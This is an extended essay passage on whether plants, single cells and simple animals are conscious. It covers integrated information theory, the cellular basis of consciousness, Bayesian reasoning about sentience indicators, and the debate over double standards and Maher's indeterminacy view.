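Fechner thought that consciousness in some form runs through all of nature. Biopsychism is the narrower view that all living things are conscious. According to the 2025 paper *Neurobiological emergentism*, the term dates from 1892 and is usually credited to the biologist Ernst Haeckel.

### Integrated information in two lamps

Under integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, a system is conscious if its parts together carry information that they do not carry separately. Phi is the amount of this extra information. The system does not need to have neurons or be alive.

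The best argument for IIT concerns the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. People who lose it remain conscious, while damage to far fewer neurons elsewhere can end consciousness. Supporters of IIT say this is because the cerebellum consists largely of separate circuits working side by side, whereas the cortex is densely interconnected. If interconnection is what matters, there is no obvious reason why the connected parts have to be neurons.

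To see how phi works, suppose two lamps, A and B, are each either on or off and update once a second. In one arrangement, each lamp copies the other's previous state. In another, each lamp copies its own previous state.

In either arrangement, an observer who sees both lamps can work out whether each was on or off a second ago. That is two bits of information, one for each yes-or-no question. If the lamps don't affect each other, an observer who sees only lamp A can still work out A's own past state, which is one bit, and the same holds for B. But if the lamps copy each other, an observer who sees only A can work out B's past state and learns nothing about A's.

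In a simplified form of an early version of the theory, phi is the information the whole system carries about its past, minus the information each part carries about its own past:

| Arrangement | Both lamps together | Lamp A alone | Lamp B alone | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lamp copies the other | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Each lamp copies itself | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

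Segundo-Ortin and Calvo note that theorists disagree substantially about how to compute phi. Later versions of the theory would give the connected lamps a different number. They also require influence to run both ways, so phi would be zero if A affected B but B never affected A.

According to IIT, a system is conscious if its phi is above zero and it is not part of another system with a higher phi. The connected lamps therefore have a trace of consciousness, unless they belong to a system with a higher phi. Supporters of IIT accept this result, because they think consciousness comes in degrees and the lamps would have almost none. Many critics think it refutes the theory. Proponents of other theories try to avoid the minimal implementation problem by adding conditions that exclude simple systems.

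### Applying the theory to plants

The botanist Anthony Trewavas applied IIT to meristems, the regions of a plant where cells divide and new growth begins. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems as sites of conscious activity* (Trewavas, 2021) starts from the observation that if someone cuts the tip of a shoot or root in half lengthwise, neither half works as a meristem until it has regenerated. The plant then has two shoots or roots instead of one. Trewavas considers this exactly what one would expect of integrated information.

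A meristem that stops working when cut in half has parts that depend on one another, as a bicycle does, but the cut doesn't show how much information those parts carry jointly.

Trewavas's description of how the cells interact provides a better reason. They push and pull on one another through their walls, and an electrical current flows through the growing root tip. Calcium inside the cells also carries signals, and at least 250 proteins in *Arabidopsis* can bind to it. A signal changes form as it passes through a cell, then affects the neighbouring cells, which in turn affect the first. IIT requires this two-way influence, so the phi of a meristem is very probably above zero, as is the phi of a liver.

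Trewavas also proposes replacing the word "consciousness" with "awareness", by which he means sensing the surroundings and assessing them in order to act. Since all organisms do this, he concludes that plants are conscious. Few would deny that plants are aware in this sense, but Chalmers distinguishes such responsiveness from experience. As evidence of learning, Trewavas cites cases in which one stimulus changes the response to another, such as red light altering how a seedling bends towards blue light. *Intelligence without neurons*, a 2021 article on the dispute, replies that botanists can explain some of these cases more simply, for instance by a change in the number or activity of the plant's light receptors.

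In the same year, Mediano, Trewavas and Calvo made the more practical proposal of using tools inspired by IIT to measure how well plants integrate information, without assuming that plants are conscious. As Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe it, the plan focuses on the meristems and the vascular system that connects them, and relies mainly on electrical recordings. Researchers would look for loops that carry signals back as well as forward, and for a pattern of causes and effects that does not break down into independent parts. Some species have stems with several nested layers of vascular tissue. If these species turned out to have a higher phi, IIT could be used to rank plants by degree of consciousness.

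The search for loops could easily fail, because botanists have so far recorded only forward electrical signals in plants. If there are no return signals of any kind, the phi of the vascular network is zero, however elaborate the network looks. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* is favorable to the idea that plants are conscious, but it also predicts that IIT would give a plant a phi near zero, because plant signals are slow and travel better in some directions than in others.

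IIT could also imply that a plant's cells are conscious but the plant is not. Under the theory, only the system with the highest phi among overlapping systems is conscious. Molecules inside a cell interact far faster than cells in different organs do, so each cell may have a higher phi than the tissue around it. Trewavas describes a mature plant as a large number of conscious meristems joined together, whereas IIT might imply an enormous number of faintly conscious cells.

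Mallatt, Taiz and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information theory does not make plant consciousness more convincing*, object to an earlier article in which Calvo, Baluška and Trewavas used IIT to support plant consciousness. Calvo and colleagues assumed that all cells are conscious and that only living things are. IIT conflicts with the second assumption because it allows for consciousness in non-living systems such as circuits. This is a problem for anyone who uses IIT to support plant consciousness but denies that circuits can be conscious, though not for someone who accepts both.

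### Why nobody can calculate phi for a whole plant

To calculate phi, a researcher has to compare the whole system with the ways of dividing it into parts, because the theory uses the division that makes the least difference. There is only one way to divide two lamps, but there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide *n* units into two groups. That is 511 ways for ten units and about 4 × 10⁹⁰ for the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The researcher would then have to repeat the work for every smaller group of units to find which group has the highest phi.

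The calculation also requires knowing what the system would do next from each of its possible states, including states it never enters. Nobody knows this for even a single plant cell. It is also unclear whether a plant's units are cells, ion channels or patches of membrane, and the choice could change the result.

Researchers can calculate measures simpler than phi, as Mediano and colleagues intend. A high score on one of these would be evidence about consciousness only if the measure follows phi closely and IIT is true.

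### How well IIT has held up

In 2023, 124 scholars signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience. *The CBC theory and its entailments* lists the workspace theorist Bernard Baars, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux among the signatories. Others defended IIT, including Anil Seth and Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who has worked on the theory with Tononi.

The 2025 test by Ferrante and colleagues weakens the charge that IIT is pseudoscience, because IIT's supporters committed to predictions that could fail, and one did. They correctly predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as an image stayed on the screen. They also predicted that areas there would stay synchronised with one another while the image was visible, but the areas did not.

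We can't learn much about plants from either result. The team did not measure phi, and the predictions depended on assumptions about how the human cortex is wired as well as on the theory. A supporter could give up those assumptions and still claim that any system with phi is conscious. IIT therefore remains a serious theory with many opponents, and it is reasonable to give it some weight. But even if it is true, a root tip might have so little phi that it would be barely more conscious than the lamps, and whether anything could feel good or bad to it would be a separate question.

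### Consciousness from the first cell

The psychologist Arthur Reber developed the cellular basis of consciousness theory (CBC) with František Baluška and others. It is the best-known modern form of biopsychism. Unlike IIT, it excludes lamps and circuits, because it limits consciousness to living cells, which have an enclosing membrane, a cell-wide means of assessing information, and memory. Reber and colleagues object that IIT implies that a beaker of sand becomes conscious when shaken, because the grains begin to interact.

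Reber and colleagues argue mainly from evolution. If consciousness first appeared in some group of animals, parents that felt nothing must at some point have had offspring that felt something. The researchers call this the emergentist's dilemma, and object that nobody has identified what neurons do that other cells cannot. They find it simpler to suppose that consciousness began with the first cells, at least 3.4 billion years ago, and that every later organism inherited it.

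They also argue that organisms need consciousness to survive. An organism has to tell good conditions from bad ones, and they think one without feelings would have been an evolutionary dead end. As evidence, they cite bacteria that store memories, navigate, anticipate events and cooperate, including some that risk themselves to support other cells in their colony. They think it unlikely that a separate unfeeling mechanism evolved for each of these abilities.

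Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021), in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, look for the source of cellular consciousness in the cell's structures. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo list the main candidates as membranes that can carry electrical signals, the cytoskeleton (the cell's internal scaffolding), and certain flexible proteins. In a plant, the consciousness of many cells might combine where their electrical fields interact, most likely just behind the root tip.

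The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff also link consciousness to part of the cytoskeleton, the microtubules. They propose that consciousness occurs when quantum states in microtubules collapse into a single definite state. Plant cells and *Paramecium* have microtubules too, so the theory might extend to them. The theory would fit the finding that anaesthetics disrupt microtubules, but anaesthetics disrupt much else. Many physicists doubt that such delicate states could last long enough in a warm, wet cell.

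### Objections to conscious cells

Reber and colleagues admit that the emergentist's dilemma also applies to the CBC theory. If the first cell was conscious and the chemicals that formed it were not, consciousness still had to appear at some point. The theory moves that point from animals to the origin of life but does not explain how consciousness appeared.

The inheritance argument has a similar gap. Reber and colleagues point out that later abilities such as flight had precursors in ancient bacteria, but those bacteria could not fly. Likewise, the precursors of feeling in a bacterium need not have felt like anything. *Neurobiological emergentism* takes this position, accepting that single cells sense their surroundings but holding that sensing can occur without a nervous system or feeling.

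Birch disputes the evidence for Reber, Baluška and Miller's claim that bacteria fit the eight pain criteria very well if one deletes the references to nerves and replaces "animal" with "organism". He traced the claim's sources and found only Jennings's observations of *Stentor* from the early 1900s for learning to avoid harm. For decision-making, he found a magazine article about random variation in *E. coli*, whose author playfully suggested that the bacteria have free will. He concludes that consciousness in single cells is speculation, not a realistic possibility supported by evidence.

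Birch's remark that Jennings's work needs replication now carries less weight, because Dexter and colleagues have confirmed the series of responses on film. But *Stentor* has a nucleus and is far more complex than a bacterium, and having a hierarchy of responses is not the same as learning to avoid harm. The claim about bacteria still has almost no experimental support.

In *Cell consciousness*, Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) agree with researchers who think evolution rather than learning explains how bacteria prepare for a coming change. For example, temperature and oxygen often changed together in the bacteria's environment, so natural selection favoured mutants that happened to link their responses to the two. Robinson and colleagues also point out that most sensory pathways in bacteria work independently, with no common decision-making process.

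Chemotaxis comes closer to a decision, because the cell can choose between conflicting signals. Robinson and colleagues reply that a few chemical reactions, described by fairly simple equations, account for the whole process and rule out consciousness. This goes too far, because neuroscientists may one day describe a human decision with equations too, and the person would still be conscious. The equations do show that the behaviour is not evidence of consciousness, because we would expect the same behaviour from a cell that felt nothing.

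Some supporters of cell consciousness think cells must anticipate the route to solve a maze. According to Mallatt and colleagues, a study of social amoebas and human cancer cells found a simpler explanation. The cells break down the attractive chemical around them, which lowers its concentration just ahead, and then follow the resulting gradient round corners towards the source.

Robinson and colleagues also add to the case against the idea that plants make anaesthetics to relieve their own pain, which Reber and colleagues count as evidence. Plants keep many of these substances, such as cocaine and nicotine, in sealed compartments and release them only when the cell bursts and dies. The neighbouring cells then block out the poison, so it never reaches the living cells it would have to soothe.

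Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. Reber and colleagues deliberately treat words such as "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms. Robinson and colleagues object that this hides the step the theory most needs to justify, from cognition to experience. A cell that takes in information, stores it and acts on it has cognition in a broad sense, but it could do all of that without having any experiences.

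A further difficulty is that if every cell is conscious, a person consists of trillions of conscious beings, yet people seem to have one consciousness each. Mallatt and colleagues add that people lose consciousness through brain injuries but not through losing cells elsewhere. Reber has suggested that the body's cells handed over some of their consciousness to the nervous system when it evolved, while remaining conscious themselves. He calls this speculative, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it. Plant cells make the problem worse, since Baluška and colleagues think each one descends from four simpler cells whose consciousnesses merged into one.

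In a related objection, Robinson and colleagues point out that the brain does a great deal unconsciously, including reflexes and processing images that people never notice. They think this would be impossible if each neuron were conscious. A defender could reply that neurons might have experiences that the person does not share. But then the consciousness of cells would not explain the consciousness of people, which is the only kind we know to exist.

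### A litmus test for plants

The CBC theory and IIT both lack a practical measurement. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* offers one, a score called Pattern–Temporal Synergy that runs from 0 to 1. It comes from a new theory in which consciousness arises when five patterns of activity occur in step with one another. The 2025 paper proposes to measure them in *Mimosa*, *Arabidopsis* and Norway spruce, using electrodes, calcium imaging, and sensors for oxygen and heat:

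- how well a signal's past predicts its future
- how far the network of signals divides into distinct groups
- how much information several signals carry only in combination
- how strongly outside events drive the signals
- how activity is spread between slow and fast changes

A computer would compare each result with scrambled versions of the same recordings, then multiply the typical strength of the patterns by how much they work together. The score is zero unless the signals are in step often enough. A ten-minute recording passes if at least 75% of its short time windows score above 0.75.

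The paper predicts that ether will lower a plant's score by at least 40%, and that the score will return to 90% of its normal level within 20 minutes after the ether is removed. It contains no measurements from plants. The graph in which the scores of 12 *Arabidopsis* plants fall by 58% shows simulated data.

The paper takes the 0.75 threshold from studies of humans, where it is supposed to match the point at which people become conscious of a stimulus or lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. Those people could report their experiences, which plants cannot do. Even for humans, the fall in this score under anaesthesia is a prediction from modelling. The theory also assumes something the test would have to show, that the five patterns mean the same thing in a spruce as in a person.

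The ether experiment would not show that the score tracks experience. Ether stops electrical signals from spreading through a plant, so any measure of how well the signals coordinate should fall, whether or not the plant was conscious beforehand. The paper accepts that a low score would not rule out sentience either, and would treat plants' failure to reach the threshold mainly as a reason to adjust the theory's range. Yet it suggests that a crop that never reaches the threshold would raise no special ethical concern.

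The recordings would still be worth making because they could show how far a plant coordinates its activity and how injury or drought changes that coordination.

### If every cell passes

A researcher who thinks the Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC) theory might be true should raise the probability that a plant is conscious. But the increase is the same for every living thing, whatever the organism does.

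Suppose a researcher gives the CBC theory a 5% chance of being true, and thinks there is a 1% chance that pea plants are conscious if it is false. The combined probability that peas are conscious is about 6%. Now suppose a large experiment confirms that peas learn by association, and that this result has a likelihood ratio of 4 on the other views. The probability that peas are conscious on those views rises from 1% to about 4%, and the combined probability rises to about 9%. The 5% from the CBC theory does not change, because that theory counts peas as conscious whether or not they learn.

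| Result of the experiment | Share from the CBC theory | Share from other views | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experiment yet | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Peas learn | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| Peas do not learn | 5% | 0.2% | 5% |

The last row uses the same invented rates as before, in which 80% of conscious organisms and 20% of others learn. The total cannot fall much below 5%, however many tests the peas fail. The same minimum applies to yeast, bacteria and a human skin cell in a dish, so the theory gives no reason to single out an organism that learns.

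It also means that experiments on learning cannot test the theory. Reber and colleagues could still say that bacteria were conscious if they never learned anything, and a critic could still say that they learned without feeling, however much they learned. Reber and colleagues might reply that organisms differ in how much consciousness they have, and that richer behaviour is a sign of more. They would need to show how behaviour is related to the amount of experience, which researchers have begun to measure only in organisms with brains.

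## If an organism without neurons passes, is it conscious or is the checklist wrong?

Researchers who do not believe that every cell is conscious have to decide how to interpret the result when an organism unexpectedly passes a test. Box jellyfish, which have no brain, appear to meet the learning criterion on Crump and colleagues' checklist, and the single-celled *Stentor* may turn out to meet it too.

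In a 2023 commentary on plants, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that their abilities are not sufficient evidence of sentience by the standards researchers commonly apply to animals. Even if plants did have some of the indicators, he adds, it would be unclear whether to conclude that plants are sentient or that the indicators are inadequate.

Medicine has a similar case with a clear answer. If someone without a womb gets a positive pregnancy test, a doctor does not conclude that the patient is pregnant. The test detects a hormone that some tumours also produce. The doctor can be confident because she already knew that pregnancy was impossible. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about whether a plant or a jellyfish feels anything.

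### How a surprising pass affects the indicator

When an organism unexpectedly passes, a researcher may change their opinion of the organism, the indicator or both. Suppose a researcher thinks an indicator is equally likely to be good or poor. If the indicator is good, 80% of conscious organisms and 20% of others have it. If it is poor, 80% of both groups have it, so its presence is not evidence either way. The researcher then finds the indicator in a new organism. The table shows the results for three invented starting opinions about whether that organism is conscious.

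| Probability beforehand that the organism is conscious | Probability afterwards | Probability afterwards that the indicator is poor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 80% |
| 50% | 62% | 62% |
| 90% | 94% | 52% |

When the organism passes, someone who was almost sure that it felt nothing will mainly doubt the indicator, while someone who was almost sure that it was conscious has little reason to doubt the indicator or the organism's consciousness. Both have reasoned correctly from the same experiment, so the experiment alone cannot resolve Dung's dilemma.

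This doubt also means experiments on plants can weaken the case that animals are conscious. Suppose the researcher in the top row had been studying a crab with the same trait, and had given it a 50% chance of being conscious before considering the trait. The trait would have raised this to 62%. After finding the trait in an organism that almost certainly feels nothing, the researcher should lower the figure for the crab to about 54%.

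This calculation assumes that the indicator works equally well in every kind of organism. It may not, because sensitivity and specificity depend on the population. A trait could be good evidence of consciousness in animals but almost no evidence of it in plants. Plants could then pass without being conscious, and their passing would not show that the checklist is wrong for crabs.

Brown and Birch make a similar argument about nematodes. Critics of using trade-offs as evidence of consciousness note that these worms make simple ones through a mechanism that is plausibly too simple to support experience. Brown and Birch reply that researchers should keep trade-offs as evidence but examine what kind an animal makes and which neural mechanism produces it.

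It is sensible to tighten a criterion when an unlikely organism meets it, but if researchers did this every time, no result could ever change their minds about which organisms are conscious. Crump and colleagues come close to this when they treat a criterion as badly chosen because animals without a central nervous system can pass it. Evidence from humans would be a better reason to tighten a criterion, for example if people made the same simple kind of trade-off without being aware of it.

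### Where the starting opinions come from

Philosophers attribute consciousness to some organisms much more readily than to others. Andrews's 2023 essay *What is it like to be a crab?* reports a survey that asked philosophers which kinds of beings are conscious. About 89% of respondents accepted or leaned towards consciousness in cats, 65% in fish, 35% in flies, 24% in worms and 7% in plants. Many of them would presumably believe a positive result in fish but look for a flaw in the experiment if peas gave the same result.

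Andrews points out that the answers reflect the culture of a profession that is overwhelmingly white, male and Western. That is a reason to be less confident in them, but it does not show which way they are wrong.

Some reasons for a low starting probability do not depend on intuition. Solé (2023) argues in *Do plants have the cognitive complexity for sentience?* that plants are unlikely to have the cognitive complexity that sentience requires, because they evolved to stay in one place and adapt by changing their shape. This argument applies less well to single cells, many of which swim in search of food.

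### When five passes count as one

Starting opinions matter even when an organism passes several tests. Suppose a researcher gives a plant a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conscious, or odds of 1 to 999. The plant has five indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the indicators are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 4⁵, or 1,024. The odds become 1,024 to 999, a probability of about 51%.

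Now suppose that all five indicators have one cause, such as adaptive behaviour. Natural selection favours organisms that guard their injuries, avoid danger and adjust to changing conditions, whether or not they feel anything. Once the researcher has learned from one indicator that the plant behaves adaptively, the other four add no evidence of consciousness. The odds rise only to 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%.

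The truth could lie in between, as in the middle row of the next table, where one indicator has a ratio of 4 and each of the others adds a ratio of only 1.5. The last column shows the same results for an organism that starts with a 50% probability of being conscious.

| Relation between the five indicators | Combined ratio | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 | 51% | 99.9% |
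| Partly overlapping | about 20 | 2% | 95% |
| All from one cause | 4 | 0.4% | 80% |

Two organisms with the same score can differ greatly in how likely they are to be sentient. Crump and colleagues grade the strength of the evidence without including the starting probability, so one organism with "substantial evidence" could be probably sentient and another probably not.

The indicators probably overlap more in plants than in crabs. Half of the animal checklist concerns the nervous system, and adaptive behaviour alone would not lead a researcher to expect a nerve pathway from the claws to a particular brain region. A crab can therefore provide two fairly separate kinds of evidence, but almost all the indicators a plant can meet are behavioural, and those are the most likely to share a single cause.

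### Do critics hold plants to a double standard?

Dung's commentary was part of a debate in the journal *Animal Sentience* that began when Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023), in *Plant sentience?*, argued that scientists should take the possibility of plant sentience seriously. They think researchers leave plants out because they wrongly see plant behaviour as hardwired and underestimate plants' electrical signals. The journal published 30 commentaries and a reply. Its publisher, WellBeing International, reports in *Exploring and Debating Sentience* (2023) that most of the responses disagreed that plants are sentient. The publisher describes the article as claiming that plants are sentient, but Segundo-Ortin and Calvo wrote only that they might be.

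Their main argument is that plants have many abilities scientists once thought only animals had, including learning, communication and flexible choice. They conclude that there is "no reason to assume" that plants "are incapable of sentience too". In *Cognition is not evidence of sentience*, the plant biologist Tom Bennett (2023) objects that this argument only fails to rule out sentience and gives no evidence for it.

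Segundo-Ortin and Calvo also accuse their opponents of a double standard, and Rouleau and Levin agree in *Multiple ways to implement and infer sentience*. They point out that when an animal behaves in ways that accompany experience in humans, researchers accept the behaviour as evidence about its mind, but they dismiss similar behaviour in a plant.

Treating the same behaviour differently in two organisms can be fair. As the tables above show, the organisms may start with different probabilities of being conscious, or the indicator may be more informative in one of them. But a critic has to say what the relevant difference is. "It's a plant" is not enough, because whether plants are conscious is the question under discussion.

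Birch replies that applying the same standard to plants and animals counts against plant sentience, because nobody treats adaptive growth as evidence of sentience in animals either. He argues that sentience is a complex product of development and does not guide it. A human embryo, for example, adjusts its growth in many ways before it has a working brain.

This answers the charge for growth, but the line between growth and behaviour is less clear in plants than in animals. In *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness* (2021), the philosopher Chauncey Maher notes that textbooks usually separate behaviour from irreversible changes in form. To test peas for associative learning, Gagliano and colleagues had to treat stem growth as behaviour. A pea seedling has few ways to act except by growing, whereas an embryo develops into an animal that can act in other ways. The evidence Birch rejects is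 still weak, but a plant's failure to produce better evidence is less informative than an animal's failure would be.

Dołęga and colleagues ask for both behaviour like that of sentient animals and mechanisms that do the same job as the ones that produce that behaviour in those animals. An octopus meets more of this standard than a plant does because, as Birch points out, researchers have identified plausible neural structures for sentience in octopuses.

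### Who has to prove what?

In a commentary in *Plant sentience*, Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues (2023) credit Segundo-Ortin and Calvo with relying more on evidence and less on speculation than earlier supporters of the idea. But they accuse them of wrongly assuming that plants must be either hardwired or sentient. The human immune system, for example, is neither. It adapts to new infections and remembers them for years, yet hardly anyone thinks it has feelings of its own.

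Mallatt and colleagues also argue that plant sentience is an extraordinary claim, so its supporters should carry the full burden of proof. In Bayesian terms, the evidence needed to reach a probability of 50% depends on the starting probability. Starting from 10% requires a combined likelihood ratio of 9, while starting from 1 in 1,000 requires 999.

Calling a claim extraordinary therefore means giving it a low starting probability, and that choice needs its own defence. Scientists once treated claims about animal minds similarly. Andrews recalls that the zoologist Donald Griffin, who co-discovered echolocation in bats, wrote four books urging scientists to study animal consciousness and had little success in his own field. One textbook called it "positively foolhardy" for animal psychologists to take up the subject.

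In another commentary, Tilo Henning and Moritz Mittelbach suggest reversing the burden of proof by treating plant sentience as the null hypothesis, which stands until evidence overturns it. But choosing a default does not change how probable plant sentience is. Griffin's cause gained ground partly because researchers kept finding evidence in animals, whereas the best-known positive result in plants, on learning in peas, has so far not been reproduced in the only published replication attempt.

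A related objection is that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo do not choose the simplest explanations of what plants do. In *Plant sentience*, ten Cate (2023) illustrates this with black-headed gulls, which carry broken eggshells out of their nests after the chicks hatch. The biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues showed that this protects the chicks, because the white inside of the shell attracts predators. They investigated which features of a shell, such as its colour, size and shape, make a gull remove it, and did not conclude that gulls foresee an attack.

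A climbing bean that misses a pole and tries again behaves usefully, but this does not show that it has a goal in mind. Ten Cate argues that researchers should first work out which stimuli move the shoot and how. He does not object to calling the process cognitive in a broad sense, as long as nobody treats a useful outcome as evidence of foresight or feeling.

A simple explanation of a behaviour, such as the equations for how bacteria find food, removes the evidence of consciousness that the behaviour seemed to provide, but it does not show that the organism is unconscious.

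### Learning without feeling

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defines a sentient state as one that it feels like something to be in, and says that cows have such states but cars do not. In *Plant Sentience and the Precautionary Principle*, he points out that robots and software can already learn, remember, signal and communicate, so these abilities do not require feeling. He concludes that finding them in plants raises the probability that plants feel by no more than an infinitesimal amount.

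Harnad dismisses the possible reply that the robots could be conscious too. He argues that we cannot be completely certain that rocks do not feel either, and he would rather follow the weight of the evidence.

His example shows that learning occurs in systems that most people regard as non-conscious. But the likelihood ratio for a plant depends on how often non-conscious organisms learn, and a machine that engineers built to learn is a poor guide to that. Disconnected spinal cords are a better guide because they are living tissue that evolution produced. The robot argument would also apply to bees, since engineers can build machines that learn and choose between options.

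Harnad does not draw that conclusion about bees. He says that even the animals whose sentience is uncertain are far closer, in biology and behaviour, to species we know to be sentient than plants and single cells are. His argument rests mainly on this closeness, which is a reason for a higher starting probability. His estimate for plants seems to have fallen. In a 2016 abstract, he listed jellyfish, microbes and plants as the only genuinely uncertain cases, but in the later post he calls the evidence for feeling in plants, microbes and single cells nonexistent.

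Bennett goes further and says that no amount of evidence of cognition in plants would be evidence of sentience, though he is undecided about whether plants have something like cognition. If his rule applied to every organism, it would rule out much of the evidence for sentience in animals. Birch's theory-light approach, for example, relies on the idea that conscious perception aids certain cognitive abilities. More plausibly, some cognitive abilities are evidence of sentience, but the ones found in plants so far are not among them.

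The neuroscientist Yoram Gutfreund thinks the scientific method cannot determine which organisms are sentient, and that the search for sentience in plants exposes this weakness in the science of animal consciousness generally. This is too pessimistic if the indicators are merely less reliable than researchers had hoped. In the earlier example, a surprising pass by another organism lowered the estimate for the crab from 62% to 54%, but the trait still provided some evidence.

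### The reply

According to MINT Lab, Calvo and Segundo-Ortin's reply at the end of the debate discusses the danger of double standards and the opposite temptations to describe plants as if they were humans or as if they were animals. They also accept that a plant could have cognition without being sentient, and suggest that if plants do feel, their sentience need not be equal to that of animals.

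Accepting that cognition can occur without sentience weakens their main inference. The abilities of plants are then a reason to investigate whether plants are sentient, which is all the original article strictly asked for, but little evidence that they are.

Some suggest that plant feelings might differ from animal feelings. If they differed greatly, an animal checklist would be a poor way to detect them. Supporters of plant consciousness could then explain why plants fail it, but the criteria that plants appear to pass would also be weaker evidence.

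### What if all animals are conscious?

Andrews, the philosopher who wrote the essay on crabs, found a version of Dung's dilemma within the animal kingdom. In a 2024 article, which she summarises in *New paper in Mind & Language*, she applies the animal checklist to the nematode *C. elegans*. She reports that the worm has nociceptors and an integrative brain region, learns by association and responds to painkillers. Morphine, for example, changes how quickly it reacts to heat. According to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, this amounts to "substantial evidence" of sentience, though scientists have long presumed that nematodes are not conscious.

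Andrews sees three possible responses. Researchers could accept that the worms are conscious, reject the markers that the worms pass, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine prefers to reject the markers. She assumes that the worm is not conscious and argues that, since it has nociceptors, makes trade-offs and learns by association, these features are poor evidence of consciousness.

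Andrews would stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She argues that only a secure theory of consciousness could settle that. To help find one, she proposes that researchers assume all animals are conscious and ask *how* each one is conscious instead of *whether* it is.

Andrews's main complaint about the marker method, in *All Animals are Conscious* (2022), is that it "all but guarantees" a positive answer for any animal that researchers choose to investigate, even a sponge. One reason is that researchers extend markers from one species to another. People laugh when they are happy, so researchers treat the laugh-like chirps of rats as a sign of a similar emotion. The hormone oxytocin plays a role in human bonding, and nematodes have a related molecule that is involved in learning and mating. Faunalytics reports that when an unlikely candidate has a marker, researchers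 tend to give the marker less weight instead of dropping it. Andrews's example is language, which remains a marker even though AI systems that few people consider conscious can hold a conversation.

*Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), a review of octopuses and their relatives, partly supports her complaint. It reports that whenever a group of these animals did not meet a criterion, the reason was a lack of evidence, not a confident finding that the group had failed. However, all these animals have nervous systems, and the checklist gives clearer negative results elsewhere. Plants, for instance, fail the criterion that requires integrative brain regions.

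Andrews would reply that lacking a brain is not evidence against consciousness, because nobody knows which biology consciousness needs. She belongs to the camp Branding describes that draws no conclusion from a missing marker. But a missing marker is still slight evidence against consciousness, and evidence that weak is compatible with her caution.

Her proposal is easier to defend as a way of choosing what to study. Biologists usually work out simple cases before complicated ones, and she compares studying only mammalian brains to trying to understand addition from an electric calculator instead of an abacus. But we know an abacus can be used to add, whereas we do not know that a worm feels anything. If it does not, a researcher who assumed it did could mistake findings about how an unconscious animal works for a discovery about consciousness.

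Assuming that every animal is conscious could also distort the theory that the assumption is supposed to produce. Researchers who then looked for what conscious organisms have in common would find features that all animals share, such as having many cells and getting their energy from food, and these might have nothing to do with experience. As a partial answer, Andrews hopes that scientists will look for differences between conscious and unconscious behaviour within each species. *Dissociation between conscious and unconscious processes as a criterion for sentience* (Ivanchei, Coucke and Cleeremans, 2023) points out that the major theories require both conscious and unconscious processing. But researchers can look for such differences without first assuming that the animal is conscious.

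She treats the assumption as provisional. In a post about the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, she says that further study might show that some species are not conscious.

### Does the reasoning stop at animals?

Nothing in these arguments clearly limits them to animals. If lacking a brain does not count against a sponge, it should not count against an oak. The markers apply to plants as easily as to worms, since plants use glutamate for signalling and respond to anaesthetics. If simple systems are the best place to begin, it would make more sense to start with a single cell than with a nematode.

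Kinship with humans is a weak reason to stop at animals. Humans are more closely related to a sponge than to an oak, so we are more likely to share any given trait with the sponge. But if consciousness evolved after the ancestors of sponges and humans separated, being related to us does not make a sponge conscious. A sponge also has no neurons or brain, so it resembles a plant in the features that matter most to the animal checklist.

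Andrews seems to recognise this, and suggests in the essay on crabs that looking for consciousness in plants and fungi may become worthwhile in a few years. Limiting the assumption of consciousness to animals is therefore a practical choice about what to study now, and is not evidence that a sponge is conscious while an oak isn't. Extending the assumption to every living thing would make biopsychism the working hypothesis, and no checklist result could count against it.

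### Perhaps there is no answer yet

Both sides of Dung's dilemma depend on the assumption that a plant either is or is not conscious. Maher, who raised the point about growth, rejects this assumption. He argues that there is currently no fact of the matter, because our use of the word "conscious" has not settled whether it applies to plants.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Wilson. Druids on a remote island, who speak an old form of English, see an aeroplane for the first time. They call it a great silver bird if they first see it flying, but a great silver house if they first see it on the ground with its crew sheltering inside. Either choice fits everything they had previously meant by "bird", so before the aeroplane arrived there was no fact about whether the word applied to it.

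Words for measurements can have unsettled meanings in the same way. Before anyone knew that an object would stretch a spring less on the moon than on Earth, "weighs two pounds" could have meant either having a certain mass or being pulled by gravity with a certain force. Near the Earth's surface, objects with the same mass are pulled with about the same force.

Maher thinks "conscious" is like this. In humans, many features occur together, including a brain, flexible learning and the self-maintenance of a living body. He lists three groups of things that the word might pick out:

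- things with a working central nervous system and brain
- living things capable of unlimited associative learning
- living things that adapt and maintain themselves

A plant belongs to the last group but not to the first, and nobody has shown that it belongs to the second. He also cites the history of the word. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes used "conscious" for people who share knowledge of the same fact. In the nineteenth century Thomas Huxley saw no reason to attribute consciousness to a creature without a nervous system, while the biologist George Romanes thought feeling emerged so gradually that no one could draw a sharp line.

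Maher's view differs from that of Carruthers, who thinks there is no fact about consciousness in other animals because their brains resemble ours only to varying degrees. Maher thinks researchers will have to develop the concept of consciousness as they learn more, and might then be able to say whether plants are conscious.

Disagreement among competent speakers is weak evidence for Maher's claim. Doctors once disagreed about whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but there was a correct answer all along. Maher considers a similar objection, that "conscious" might work like "water", which referred to H₂O long before people knew any chemistry. He finds it implausible that the first uses of "conscious" picked out a single property so precisely.

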